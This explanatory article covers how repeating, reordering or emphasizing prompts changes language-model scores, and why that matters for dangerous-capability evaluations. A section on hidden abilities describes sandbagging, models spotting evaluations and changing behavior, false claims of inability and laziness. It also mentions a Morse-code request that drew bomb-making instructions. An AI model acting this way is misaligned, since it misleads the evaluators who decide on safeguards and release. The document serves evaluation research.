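# Repeating, reordering and emphasizing prompts to reveal capabilities that AI evaluations miss

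## What these prompt changes are and why evaluators care

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and a prompt is the text that a person gives it to continue. Developers and outside testers measure a model's abilities by asking it many questions in one fixed prompt format and counting the right answers. Repeating a prompt, reordering its parts, capitalizing words or adding a remark about how much the answer matters can each change the score, even though none of these changes adds information about the subject.

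The prompts below show one chemistry question in five forms. The question is a shortened version of an example in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* by Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025).

| Form | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain | Which of these is a mixture, not a compound? A. salt B. air C. water D. ammonia |
| Repeated | Which of these is a mixture, not a compound? A. salt B. air C. water D. ammonia. Which of these is a mixture, not a compound? A. salt B. air C. water D. ammonia |
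| Options first | A. salt B. air C. water D. ammonia. Which of these is a mixture, not a compound? |
| Key words in capitals | Which of these is a MIXTURE, not a COMPOUND? A. salt B. air C. water D. ammonia |
| Marked as important | This question is very important. Which of these is a mixture, not a compound? A. salt B. air C. water D. ammonia |

All five rows contain the same information, so a person who can answer one can answer the rest. But a model's score over several hundred such questions may differ from row to row. Leviathan and colleagues found that when models answered without reasoning first, repetition raised accuracy for every model they tested. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, found that capitals reliably change which words a model weighs most heavily, but sometimes raise accuracy and sometimes lower it.

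A *salience manipulation* is a change that makes part of a prompt more prominent, through repetition, order, capitals or words of emphasis, without adding information about the answer. Capitalizing MIXTURE in the question meets this definition, but capitalizing AIR, the correct option, would give away the answer, and a higher score would then reflect what the experimenter knew. The definition also excludes other ways of improving a prompt, such as worked examples, background facts or an instruction to reason step by step.

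### Tokens, attention and order

Before text reaches a model, software cuts it into tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks, and gives each one a number. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. In English a token averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, and capitalization can change the tokens, so "red" and "Red" may reach the model as different numbers. The capitalized row of the table is therefore the same question to a human reader but a different input to the model. The model had to learn any connection between "mixture" and "MIXTURE" from its training text.

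Each token then becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the usual height of the stack as 12 to 96 layers or more. At every layer the model recomputes each token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, through a mechanism called attention. In the textbook's simplified form, the output for the token at position *i* is a weighted sum:

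aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, over all positions j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the vector at position *j*, and the weight αᵢⱼ determines how much that position contributes. To get the weights, the model compares the vector at *i* with the vector at each position *j*, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. This is one reason emphasis might have a downside, since capitals that draw weight to one phrase would take it from another.

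The condition j ≤ i is the rule of *causal attention*, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Raschka, in *causal attention*, illustrates it with the words "the cat sat", where the vector for "cat" can use "the" and "cat" but not "sat". The rule is needed because these models are trained to predict the next token at every position of a passage at once, and a model with access to later tokens could copy the answer. The same restriction applies when someone uses the finished model, though a token can still draw on text far back in the prompt.

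In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "it" means the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would mean the road. The model can't use that last word when computing the vector for "it", because the word comes later. Only the vectors for later tokens can draw on both words.

The same thing happens to the options in the chemistry question. In the plain form, the options come after the question, so the vectors for "salt" and "air" can reflect that the question asks for a mixture. With the options first, the model computes those vectors before it processes the question. The last position in the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, can still draw on everything, but the vectors for the options were computed without the question. Repeating the prompt offers a way around this, because every token in the second copy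 can draw on the whole of the first. Leviathan and colleagues give this as their reason for trying repetition. It is a good reason to expect an effect, but it does not establish that any gain in accuracy comes about this way.

Causal attention is less useful for predicting the effect of a line such as "This question is very important." If the line comes first, every later token can draw on it, but how it changes the answer depends on what followed such remarks in the model's training.

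### Immediate answers and written reasoning

Each pass through the model's stack of layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again. If the model must answer at once with a single letter, called an *immediate answer*, it has to do all its work before that letter appears. In *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, the model first writes out intermediate steps, and each written token becomes input for later passes. Many current models do this by default without showing it to the user, so a one-letter reply may still follow written reasoning. OpenAI, for example, describes "reasoning tokens" that its reasoning models generate before the visible answer.

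The distinction matters because a forward pass can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in series, where each step needs the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the longest possible chain of elementary operations, such as single additions or multiplications, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the upper bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, which gives 11,662 at the maximum length.

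Under this formula, repeating a prompt once doubles the number of positions at which the model can work in parallel, but adds only 20 steps to a bound of more than 11,000. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about *filler text*, meaning irrelevant tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. Because the filler is fixed in advance, the model cannot use it to record a result and build on it, and the extra computation stays within a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning can record and build on results. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared written reasoning with direct answers on mathematics problems that need many serial steps, and found the expected large gains on both benchmarks and in all three models. So a longer prompt may let a model do more computation in parallel, but it is a poor substitute for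 written reasoning.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation decides

Losing a few points to the layout of a prompt matters more in a *dangerous-capability evaluation* than in most benchmarks. These evaluations test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, and developers and governments use them to decide on safeguards or release. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from 11 countries, says they cover subjects including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons knowledge, psychological manipulation and the ability to act autonomously. Evaluators compare the results with risk thresholds, and crossing one should trigger a specific response. A forum post, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends expressing each threshold as a test score, with a safety buffer in case the developer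 has failed to bring out everything the model can do.

Such judgments already affect who can use a model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered one of its models too disruptive for any existing safeguards and gave only a handful of organizations access. Less than three months later, the company released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against using it to hack infrastructure or answer sensitive biology questions.

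A score that is too low can lead a developer to release a model with protections that are too weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, which may exceed it by an unknown amount. For a test to rule out misuse, evaluators would have to be better than attackers at finding those abilities, which is hard because so many people will try a popular model after release. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until the system was public. Morse code is not a salience manipulation, but the case shows that the form of a request can greatly affect how a model responds.

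*Elicitation* is the work evaluators do after a model is trained to get it to show what it can do, using prompts, tools or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists methods such as prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line and choosing the best of several answers. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A *latent capability* is an ability that a model has but does not show under the first prompt used. According to *The Elicitation Game*, researchers have uncovered latent capabilities in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

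*Under-elicitation* means reporting a score below what a model could reach with effort that a plausible user would make, which may be less than the best score anyone could obtain. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly aims at the capabilities that are "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". What counts as plausible depends on the user, since malicious actors differ in skill, expertise and computing power. Salience manipulations are an easy case because anyone can paste a prompt twice. If doing so raised a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, nobody could dismiss the higher score as requiring too much effort.

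Someone could also dismiss the gain as a *prompt artifact*, a change in score caused by something other than the ability being measured, such as a hint, a scoring quirk or luck. Song and colleagues warn that existing benchmarks are often poor at separating actual capabilities from "test-taking artifacts", and METR gives the example of a bug that awards a high score to an incorrect solution. In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR acknowledges that its own elicitation procedure may understate a model's abilities if evaluators miss an easily fixable weakness, and overstate them if evaluators excuse failures that reflect real limits.

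Overstating a model's capabilities can also cause problems. Song and colleagues note that early action against a risk can prove unnecessary or ineffective, and safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. For example, Anthropic later changed Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards in a way that, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, substantially reduced false positives (interventions against harmless requests). An inflated test score did not necessarily cause those false positives, but it would cause the same kind of problem. It is therefore not safe for evaluators to simply choose the prompt wording that gives the highest score.

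### Three reasons for a hidden ability

When a model fails a question that it could have answered, there are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A model may fail a task because it did not use the prompt well, even though the prompt contained everything it needed. It may have given too little weight to a condition stated early on, or read the options before the question that gave them meaning. Repetition, reordering and capitals are most obviously suited to this problem. It is less clear how evaluators should classify such failures. METR distinguishes "spurious" failures, which a small and general fix would remove and which evaluators should therefore correct, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. It classes trouble with using earlier information as real, but if repeating the prompt reliably cured that trouble, it would seem to be spurious. The fix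 would have to be general, however. METR counts advice that could go into every prompt as a legitimate correction, but treats failure for lack of a task-specific hint as a real limitation. By that standard, repeating every question is acceptable, while choosing by hand which words to capitalize in each one is more doubtful. METR describes its categories as informed guesses that have not been confirmed by experiment.

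A model may also fail because it has too little computation before answering. It might interpret an arithmetic problem correctly and have learned the method, yet be unable to finish the calculation in one forward pass. Written reasoning addresses this directly. Repeated prompts and filler text could help to the extent that the model can split the work into parts and do them in parallel.

The remaining possibility is that the model was disposed not to perform. METR's examples include ethical refusals, false claims of inability and "laziness", where a model does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish it. The extreme case is *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals its true capability in a test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behavior to match,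 which gives evaluators some reason to worry about sandbagging. Emphasis is the most natural salience manipulation to try here, since saying that a question is important might make a model try harder even though it adds no information about chemistry. It is less clear why repeating a question would overcome a refusal to answer it.

A single prompt change may act on several of these causes at once. Repeating a prompt lets the model read the answer options with the question already in context, adds token positions for parallel computation, and could also suggest to the model that somebody cares about the answer. Experimenters can't tell from a higher score alone which of these made the difference, so they need comparisons that separate them. For example, padding the prompt to the same length with meaningless characters adds positions without repeating the question.

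The balance among the three causes probably also differs between ordinary benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities. Most of the direct evidence on salience manipulations comes from ordinary benchmarks, and much of it concerns short questions with immediate answers. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to let a model reason in writing and use a command line at the very least. A model that can write may restate the question for itself, as Leviathan and colleagues observe that reasoning models often do, and it can work through a calculation in as many steps as its budget allows, so repeating the prompt has less to fix. On long tasks, though, instructions that lie far behind the current step become a problem again, and more room to write or better tools won't necessarily help if a model is disposed to underperform.

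## Repeating the prompt

The simplest salience manipulation is to send the whole prompt twice. To show why this might help, Leviathan and colleagues built a task called NameIndex, in which the prompt is a list of 50 names followed by the question "What's the 25th name?"

With one copy of the prompt, the model computes the vectors for "Paul Sanchez" before it reaches the question. Those vectors can draw on the 24 earlier names, so they may carry some information about the name's place in the list, but they can't reflect that the question asks for the 25th name. Only the vectors for the question, at the end of the prompt, can draw on both the list and the number 25, so the model can't single out the right name from the 50 until then.

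With two copies, the model processes the first as it would a single copy, but everything in the second copy comes after the first copy's question. When the model computes the vectors for the second "Paul Sanchez", it can use the request for the 25th name and the complete first copy of the list. It could therefore mark that name as the answer, so that at the last position it only has to find the mark. Leviathan and colleagues did not look inside the models to check this, but they found that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, got 21.33% of NameIndex prompts right with one copy and 97.33% with two.

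Repeating the prompt lets tokens in the second copy draw on the whole prompt, without any change to the model. Switching off causal attention while the model processes the prompt would also let early tokens draw on later ones. But *Just Pass Twice* (2026), which uses duplicated input to find names in text, notes that this fails in a trained model because the resulting attention patterns are unlike those in its training.

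### Embeddings and re-reading prompts

Researchers had already used repetition to get better embeddings, which are vectors that represent text for purposes such as search. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes echo embeddings, a method by Springer and colleagues that puts a text in the prompt twice and takes the embedding from the second copy, for the same reason as in NameIndex.

Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, applied repetition to labeling individual words, for example as parts of a person's name. They trained the models further on repeated text, so their results show what repetition can do for models trained on it. For Gemma-7B, they report an average score of 73.5 without repetition and 81.7 with one repeat, where 100 means no missed or mistaken labels. Two and four repeats both gave about 82.8.

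Prompt repetition developed directly from a technique called re-reading. In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) gave models a question, then the words "Read the question again:" and the same question a second time. They tested this on 14 datasets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. On arithmetic, the OpenAI model davinci-003 gained an average of 3.81 percentage points when it answered directly and 2.22 points when it reasoned in writing. ChatGPT's results were less consistent. It improved in 71% of the experiments but lost 4.33 points on one set of algebra problems. Xu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had seen some of these datasets with worked solutions in training, and that an extra instruction disrupted what it had learned.

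They also plotted the attention weights in Llama 2, an open model from Meta, while it processed a repeated question. Tokens in the second copy placed clear weight on words that came later in the first copy, so the model does use the access to later words that repetition provides. The plot can't show whether this is why the answers improve.

The gains from re-reading mostly failed to replicate in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024), which tested the technique on six models with 750 hand-checked questions. Both sizes of Llama 3 improved significantly, but the other four models did not, including GPT-3.5, the model behind the ChatGPT results. This may be partly because the prompts let models write at any length before a marked final answer, and a model that works through a problem in writing benefits less from a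 second copy of the question.

### Seventy comparisons without reasoning

Leviathan and colleagues tested repetition on a larger scale and on stronger models. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and DeepSeek-V3. In the main experiment they asked the models not to reason before answering.

Five of the benchmarks were public. ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA contain multiple-choice science questions, MMLU-Pro has harder multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GSM8K and MATH contain math problems. The other two were NameIndex and a similar task called MiddleMatch, in which the model gets a list of 40 entries with many repeats and must find the name directly between two others. The researchers ran each multiple-choice benchmark twice, once with the question before the options and once with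 the options first. This made ten settings, or 70 comparisons across the seven models.

A comparison counted as a win or a loss only when a question-by-question statistical test gave a p-value below 0.1. Repetition won 47 comparisons and lost none, with no significant difference in the other 23. The threshold is lenient, but if repetition had no effect, only about seven of the 70 comparisons would pass it by chance, and roughly half of those would be losses.

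Leviathan and colleagues designed NameIndex and MiddleMatch to show repetition at its best, so these two tasks, which account for 14 of the 70 comparisons, inflate the total somewhat. Even if repetition won all 14, it still won 33 of the 56 comparisons on public benchmarks, so the result does not depend on the invented tasks. But the jump from 21% to 97% is a poor guide to what an evaluator would see on an ordinary test.

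On the multiple-choice benchmarks, repeating the prompt helped more when the options came before the question. This fits the explanation based on causal attention, and it means that some of the benefit comes from making up for a poor layout. Most test designers already put the question first, so they have less to gain from repetition.

### Testing the explanation

Leviathan and colleagues tested whether extra length alone explains the gains. They added periods to the original prompt until it was as long as the repeated version, followed by an instruction to ignore them and answer the question above. This padding did not improve the tested models' performance, although experiments by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggest that some newer models can benefit from filler text on mathematics problems.

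The padding control can't rule out that a second copy works as emphasis. In a slightly relevant variant, Leviathan and colleagues put the words "Let me repeat that:" between the two copies, which draws attention to the repetition, and found similar results on most tasks and models. A fuller test would compare repetition with a line of emphasis that doesn't repeat any of the prompt.

Stronger evidence for the role of causal attention comes from Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, who studied reading-comprehension questions with a passage, a question and four options. Across 21 open models with up to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came first and 54.54% when it came last. In the second arrangement, the model computes the vectors for the options without the passage. Ok and Lee then intervened on that specific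 connection in several ways:

- With the passage first, they blocked the options from drawing on it and left all other connections alone. Accuracy fell by 26.8 points.
- With the passage last, they replaced the options' vectors in the later layers with vectors computed when the passage came first. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points.
- With the passage last, they simply repeated the options after it. Accuracy rose by 8.2 points, which closed more than half of the gap.

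The first of these results probably overstates how much the options' access to the passage matters. The blocked models scored 12 points below the same models with the passage last, even though the options lacked access to the passage in both conditions, so some of the drop must have come from the blocking itself. The other two interventions are stronger evidence, because they improved performance by giving the options access to the passage. Ok and Lee also checked whether models forgot the options when the passage came last, and found that they recalled them at least as well as when it came first. In models whose attention runs in both directions, the order of the parts made almost no difference.

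These experiments repeated only the options in one kind of test. They make it likely that repeating the whole prompt works the same way when the layout separates things the model needs to compare, but they can't show that this explains every gain on, for example, a mathematics benchmark.

### With written reasoning

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, the benefit of repeating the prompt mostly disappeared. Repetition won 5 of 28 comparisons, lost 1 and tied 22. The researchers had expected this, because when a model restates the request in its reasoning, the restatement works much like a second copy.

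More recent models also copy a great deal. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of seven models' reasoning repeated text from the prompt when they worked on mathematics problems embedded in long inputs. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the share of three-item sequences in the reasoning that also appeared in the prompt ranged from 20.0% for Claude to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Some overlap is unavoidable when a model discusses the names and numbers in a problem, but longer matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and at 64,000 tokens more than half of the ten-item sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning were direct copies.

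Written reasoning reduces the problem but does not entirely remove it. In Ok and Lee's experiment, it cut the gap between the two orders by about half, from 14.72 points to 7.47. The gains that Xu and colleagues found for davinci-003 persisted when the model reasoned in writing. Both studies used models much weaker than today's leading ones. Ok and Lee also tried a larger model from Google's Gemini family, for which reasoning closed 83.4% of the gap.

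The effect of repetition on dangerous-capability evaluations therefore depends heavily on the format of the test. Repeating the opening prompt will probably add little to a long hacking task in which the model reasons as it goes. A multiple-choice test of biological weapons knowledge, in which the model answers immediately, is much closer to the conditions in which repetition helped. Leviathan and colleagues did not include a test of that kind, so the size of any gain is unknown.

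### Repeating only the question

*Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) seems at first to contradict these results. It tested five models on questions from three reading-comprehension datasets, with the question appearing one, three or five times, and found no significant effect. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, were also among the seven that Leviathan and colleagues tested, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

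Much of the difference comes from what the researchers repeated. Shaier and colleagues usually put the passage first and then repeated only the question, so no part of the passage came after the question. The equivalent in NameIndex would be giving the list once and then asking for the 25th name three times. The later copies of the question can draw on the list, but the first copy already could, and repeating the question doesn't improve the vectors for the names.

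| Design | Order of the parts | Can any copy of the passage draw on the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | passage, question | No |
| Question repeated | passage, question, question, question | No |
| Question on both sides | question, passage, question | Yes |
| Whole prompt repeated | passage, question, passage, question | Yes |

Shaier and colleagues also tried placing the question on both sides of the passage. Accuracy was almost the same as with a plain prompt, which fits the theory less well, because the model could now process the passage with the question in mind. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, scored 63% both ways on HotPotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one document. Finding a stated fact in a passage may be easy enough for the model to do at the last tokens of the prompt, without earlier access to the question. On SQuAD, the simplest of the datasets,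 most scores were already above 90%, which left little room for improvement. Repetition evidently helps only when the model needs access to the question while processing the passage and would otherwise lack it.

In another part of the study, the models answered from memory, without a passage, so repeating the question meant repeating the whole prompt. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 stayed within about a point of their original scores. Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, improved on all three datasets, with the largest gain on HotPotQA, from 24% to 30% with five copies of the question. A short factual question has no answer options and few early words whose meaning depends on later ones, and repeating it won't supply a fact the model doesn't know. Free-response tests of hazardous knowledge may therefore be less sensitive to repetition than multiple-choice tests on the same subject.

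The statistical methods also differ. Shaier and colleagues pooled all models, datasets and layouts in a single test, which gave a p-value of 0.70. That is good evidence against a general benefit from repeating the question, but the test could easily miss a benefit limited to smaller models answering from memory, because losses elsewhere would offset it.

### Newer models and partial repetition

Leviathan and colleagues at Google ran their tests in February and March 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models. No published study appears to have repeated the full set of comparisons on the leading models of 2026. The closest is *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which university researchers who wanted to make repetition more efficient compared one copy of the prompt, two copies and their own method on three small open models. Only one of those models,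 Google's Gemma 4, is from 2026.

The PartRep method repeats only the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. It scores each token tᵢ by its negative log-likelihood, −log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), which is large when the model gives the token a low probability based on the tokens before it. In "Which of these is a mixture", "of" is easy to predict after "Which" and would score low, while "mixture" would score high. The idea is that the surrounding text already conveys most of what a predictable word contributes, so repeating it adds little. To avoid a full extra pass through the model, a small added network uses the vectors partway through the model's layers to estimate which tokens will score high. PartRep then adds the top 15% of tokens to the end of the prompt, after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens".

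These are the accuracy figures, in percent, for Qwen2.5-3B, the model that Widjaja and colleagues tested most fully:

| Benchmark | One copy | Two copies | PartRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 79.8 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| MedQA | 47.5 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| SciQ | 90.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.8 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
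| Average | 66.9 | 68.5 | 68.3 |

Two copies of the prompt helped on five of the seven benchmarks, which supports the general finding of Leviathan and colleagues. The gain on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, is perhaps the most relevant to tests of specialist knowledge. The model also improved on GSM8K, where it could write up to 3,000 tokens, so a small model may benefit from repetition even when it has room to reason.

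But repetition also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, by 2.2 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma 4's accuracy on MMLU also fell, from 74.0% to 72.9%, while Llama 3.2's rose slightly. The finding of no losses in 70 comparisons therefore does not hold for every model and benchmark, and an evaluator who used only repeated prompts could understate some scores.

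PartRep avoided the loss on MMLU, possibly because it adds less text. Its prompt combines repetition with words of emphasis, which makes the source of the gain harder to identify. But Widjaja and colleagues found that repeating predictable or randomly chosen tokens was much less effective, so the instruction to pay attention can't have produced the whole gain. PartRep chooses tokens using only the prompt and the model, without drawing on the answer key. However, its added network needs separate training for each model and access to the model's internal vectors, so an outside tester with only public access could repeat the whole prompt but couldn't use PartRep.

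### Too many copies

Using more than two copies of a prompt sometimes helps further. Leviathan and colleagues found that three copies often did substantially better than two on NameIndex and MiddleMatch, but made little difference on most other tasks. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K peaked at two or three copies of the question and then declined. They suggest that the model may treat the repeated questions as examples to imitate and start writing out the question itself, and that text with many copies of a question is unlike what the model saw in training. The labeling experiments by Kukić and colleagues are consistent with the second explanation, because extra repeats did no harm to models that had trained on repeated text.

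Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, found that the effect of extra copies also depends on where the model produces its answer. Wang repeated a single word up to 30 times and measured the probability the model gave that word at a later position. When that position came directly after the repeated block, the probability rose with the number of copies and then leveled off. When a new sentence such as "The word I keep thinking about is" separated the two, the probability rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after 30.

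All 13 models in the study showed this decline from the peak to some degree, and it also appeared in Spanish, Chinese, German and French. Replacing the block with 30 copies of an unrelated word, or with random filler, reduced the probability of the target word to almost zero, so the pattern depends on repeating the target. In the one pair that Wang compared, the version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained to follow instructions had a larger decline than the base version.

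A prompt with 30 copies of one word is very different from a prompt with two copies of an exam question. For 11 of the 13 models, the average probability peaked at three copies or more, so the result gives little reason to worry about a single repeat. But it suggests that a benefit from two copies may not grow with ten. Experimenters should also keep the last words of the prompt the same when they vary the number of copies, because any text added after the final copy could change the effect they are trying to measure.

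Repetition may also strengthen the misleading parts of a prompt. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) gives examples in which repeating an assertion in the prompt changed a model's answer, though the effect varied between models and sometimes leveled off or did not appear. Repeating a test question also repeats any false premise in it, which could lower scores on questions with deliberate traps. The researchers who tested whole-prompt repetition did not examine such questions separately.

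### The cost on long inputs

Repeating a short prompt adds very little time, because it lengthens only the prompt, which the model can process in parallel. Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition did not lengthen the answers and increased response times only for the Claude models on very long requests. They caution that network delays and server load could have affected these timings.

However, computation grows faster than prompt length. The number of comparisons between tokens in attention is roughly proportional to the square of the length, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples it. The memory needed to store the tokens' vectors doubles. On the short benchmarks that Widjaja and colleagues used, averaging about 235 tokens, other operations dominated and total computation only doubled. PartRep used 79.0% of the computation of full repetition and 59.4% of the memory. As prompts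 get longer, attention takes up a larger share of the computation and full repetition becomes less attractive.

Long inputs can also reduce accuracy. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The study did not test repetition, and a second copy of the same text may reduce accuracy less than new material does. The direct evidence covers only shorter inputs. On RULER, a benchmark for long inputs, Widjaja and colleagues found that repeating the prompt raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B from 77.7% to 79.2% at 4,000 tokens and from 80.0% to 82.3% at 8,000, but left it at 72.3% at 16,000. An AI agent's working record can be much longer than that, and a second copy will not fit if the prompt takes up more than half of the text a model can accept.

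## Repeats and filler text as room for computation

A second copy of a prompt may also help by giving the model room for more computation, apart from letting it re-read the problem. The model computes a vector at each extra token after the problem and can draw on all of these vectors when it answers. Filler text also adds tokens but doesn't repeat the problem, so experimenters can use it to study this effect separately.

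### More positions but no more layers

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" To answer immediately, a model has to recall 74 and 6 and add them within the last few positions of the prompt. If ten dots come between the question and the answer, the model can use the question at every dot. It could recall 74 at some dots and 6 at others, then add them just before it answers. But a dot passes through the same number of layers as any other token, so the model still has to recall both numbers in early enough layers to leave later ones for the addition.

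Filler can give a model room for computation only if it comes after the problem. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where Greenblatt works, points out that causal attention prevents a model from using filler at the start of a prompt to work on a problem that comes later. Brauer and colleagues confirmed that filler before the question did not improve performance on their tasks.

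Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, describe the limits of filler in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. For an input of n tokens, a circuit with a constant number of layers and a number of operations polynomial in n can reproduce what a standard language model computes before its next token. Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens makes the input longer, but a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial:

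poly(poly(n)) = poly(n)

Filler makes the circuit wider but leaves its depth constant. A model with filler can therefore still solve only the problems that such circuits can solve, a class known as TC⁰. Deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network is probably outside this class, but a model can do it with enough written reasoning.

Filler can still help with problems inside the class. Pfau and colleagues used a task called 3SUM, in which the input is a list of short rows of digits and the model must say whether any three rows add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum:

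∃ i, j, k: xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ ≡ 0 (mod 10)

Checking every group of three takes about n³ operations. With filler, the model can use each dot to add up one pair of rows, then check in the next layer whether a third row completes that pair. At the answer position, it only has to check whether any dot had a match. A small four-layer model learned to do this perfectly with dots but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps.

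The limit on depth applies to models that run each layer once per token. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that runs some layers repeatedly. Such a model could do more steps in sequence before it writes anything, so results from ordinary models may not apply to it.

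### Early tests of filler

The first tests of filler text on commercial models mostly found no benefit. Pfau and colleagues cite two sets of experiments from 2023, by Lanham and colleagues and by Sachan, in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. In Sachan's experiments, GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on GSM8K but did not clearly improve on three other mathematics tasks.

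The 3SUM experiments suggested why most models did not benefit. The small model learned to use dots only when its training data also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. It did not learn to use dots from solutions that were more like human reasoning, with later steps depending on earlier ones. Most reasoning in ordinary text has dependent steps like these, so a model trained on it seemed unlikely to learn to use dots, although Pfau and colleagues did not rule out that larger models would.

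Other researchers trained models to use extra tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) credits Goyal and colleagues with introducing "pause" tokens, which give a model time to compute before it responds. According to Brauer and colleagues, these tokens helped across benchmarks when the model had them from the start of training, but gave mixed results when developers added them only at the end.

### Greenblatt's experiments

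In December 2025, Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reported that many newer models benefit from filler without any special training. He used two sets of problems. One consisted of 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, such as:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The double slash means division rounded down, and the answer is 2034. Five of the six operations have to happen in order, and only 77 − −56 can happen alongside the others, so it isn't obvious that parallel computation would help with these problems.

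The other set contained 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, and from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs.

Greenblatt began each prompt with ten solved examples from the same set and told the model to answer immediately with only a number. For Anthropic's models, he also wrote the first word of the reply, "Answer:", so the model had to continue with its answer. For other models, he put that word at the end of the prompt. He then varied the number of copies of the problem, or added filler that counted up to a chosen number, such as "Filler: 1 2 3".

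These are the accuracy figures, in percent, for different numbers of copies:

| Copies of the problem | Opus 4.5, arithmetic | Opus 4.5, competition math | Haiku 3.5, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2 | 45.2 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 49.2 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 51.3 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 59.8 | not tested | 9.3 |
| 40 | 59.9 | not tested | 9.4 |

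For Claude Opus 4.5, nearly two-thirds of the gain on arithmetic came from the first extra copy, and almost none came after five. Filler also helped. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's arithmetic score from 46.8% to 58.7%, and counting to 300 raised its competition score from 45.2% to 51.0%. Too much filler could lower scores. With a count to 1,000, Opus 4.5 fell back to 55.5% on arithmetic, and GPT-4.1, which gained nothing from shorter filler, dropped from 15.8% to 11.0%.

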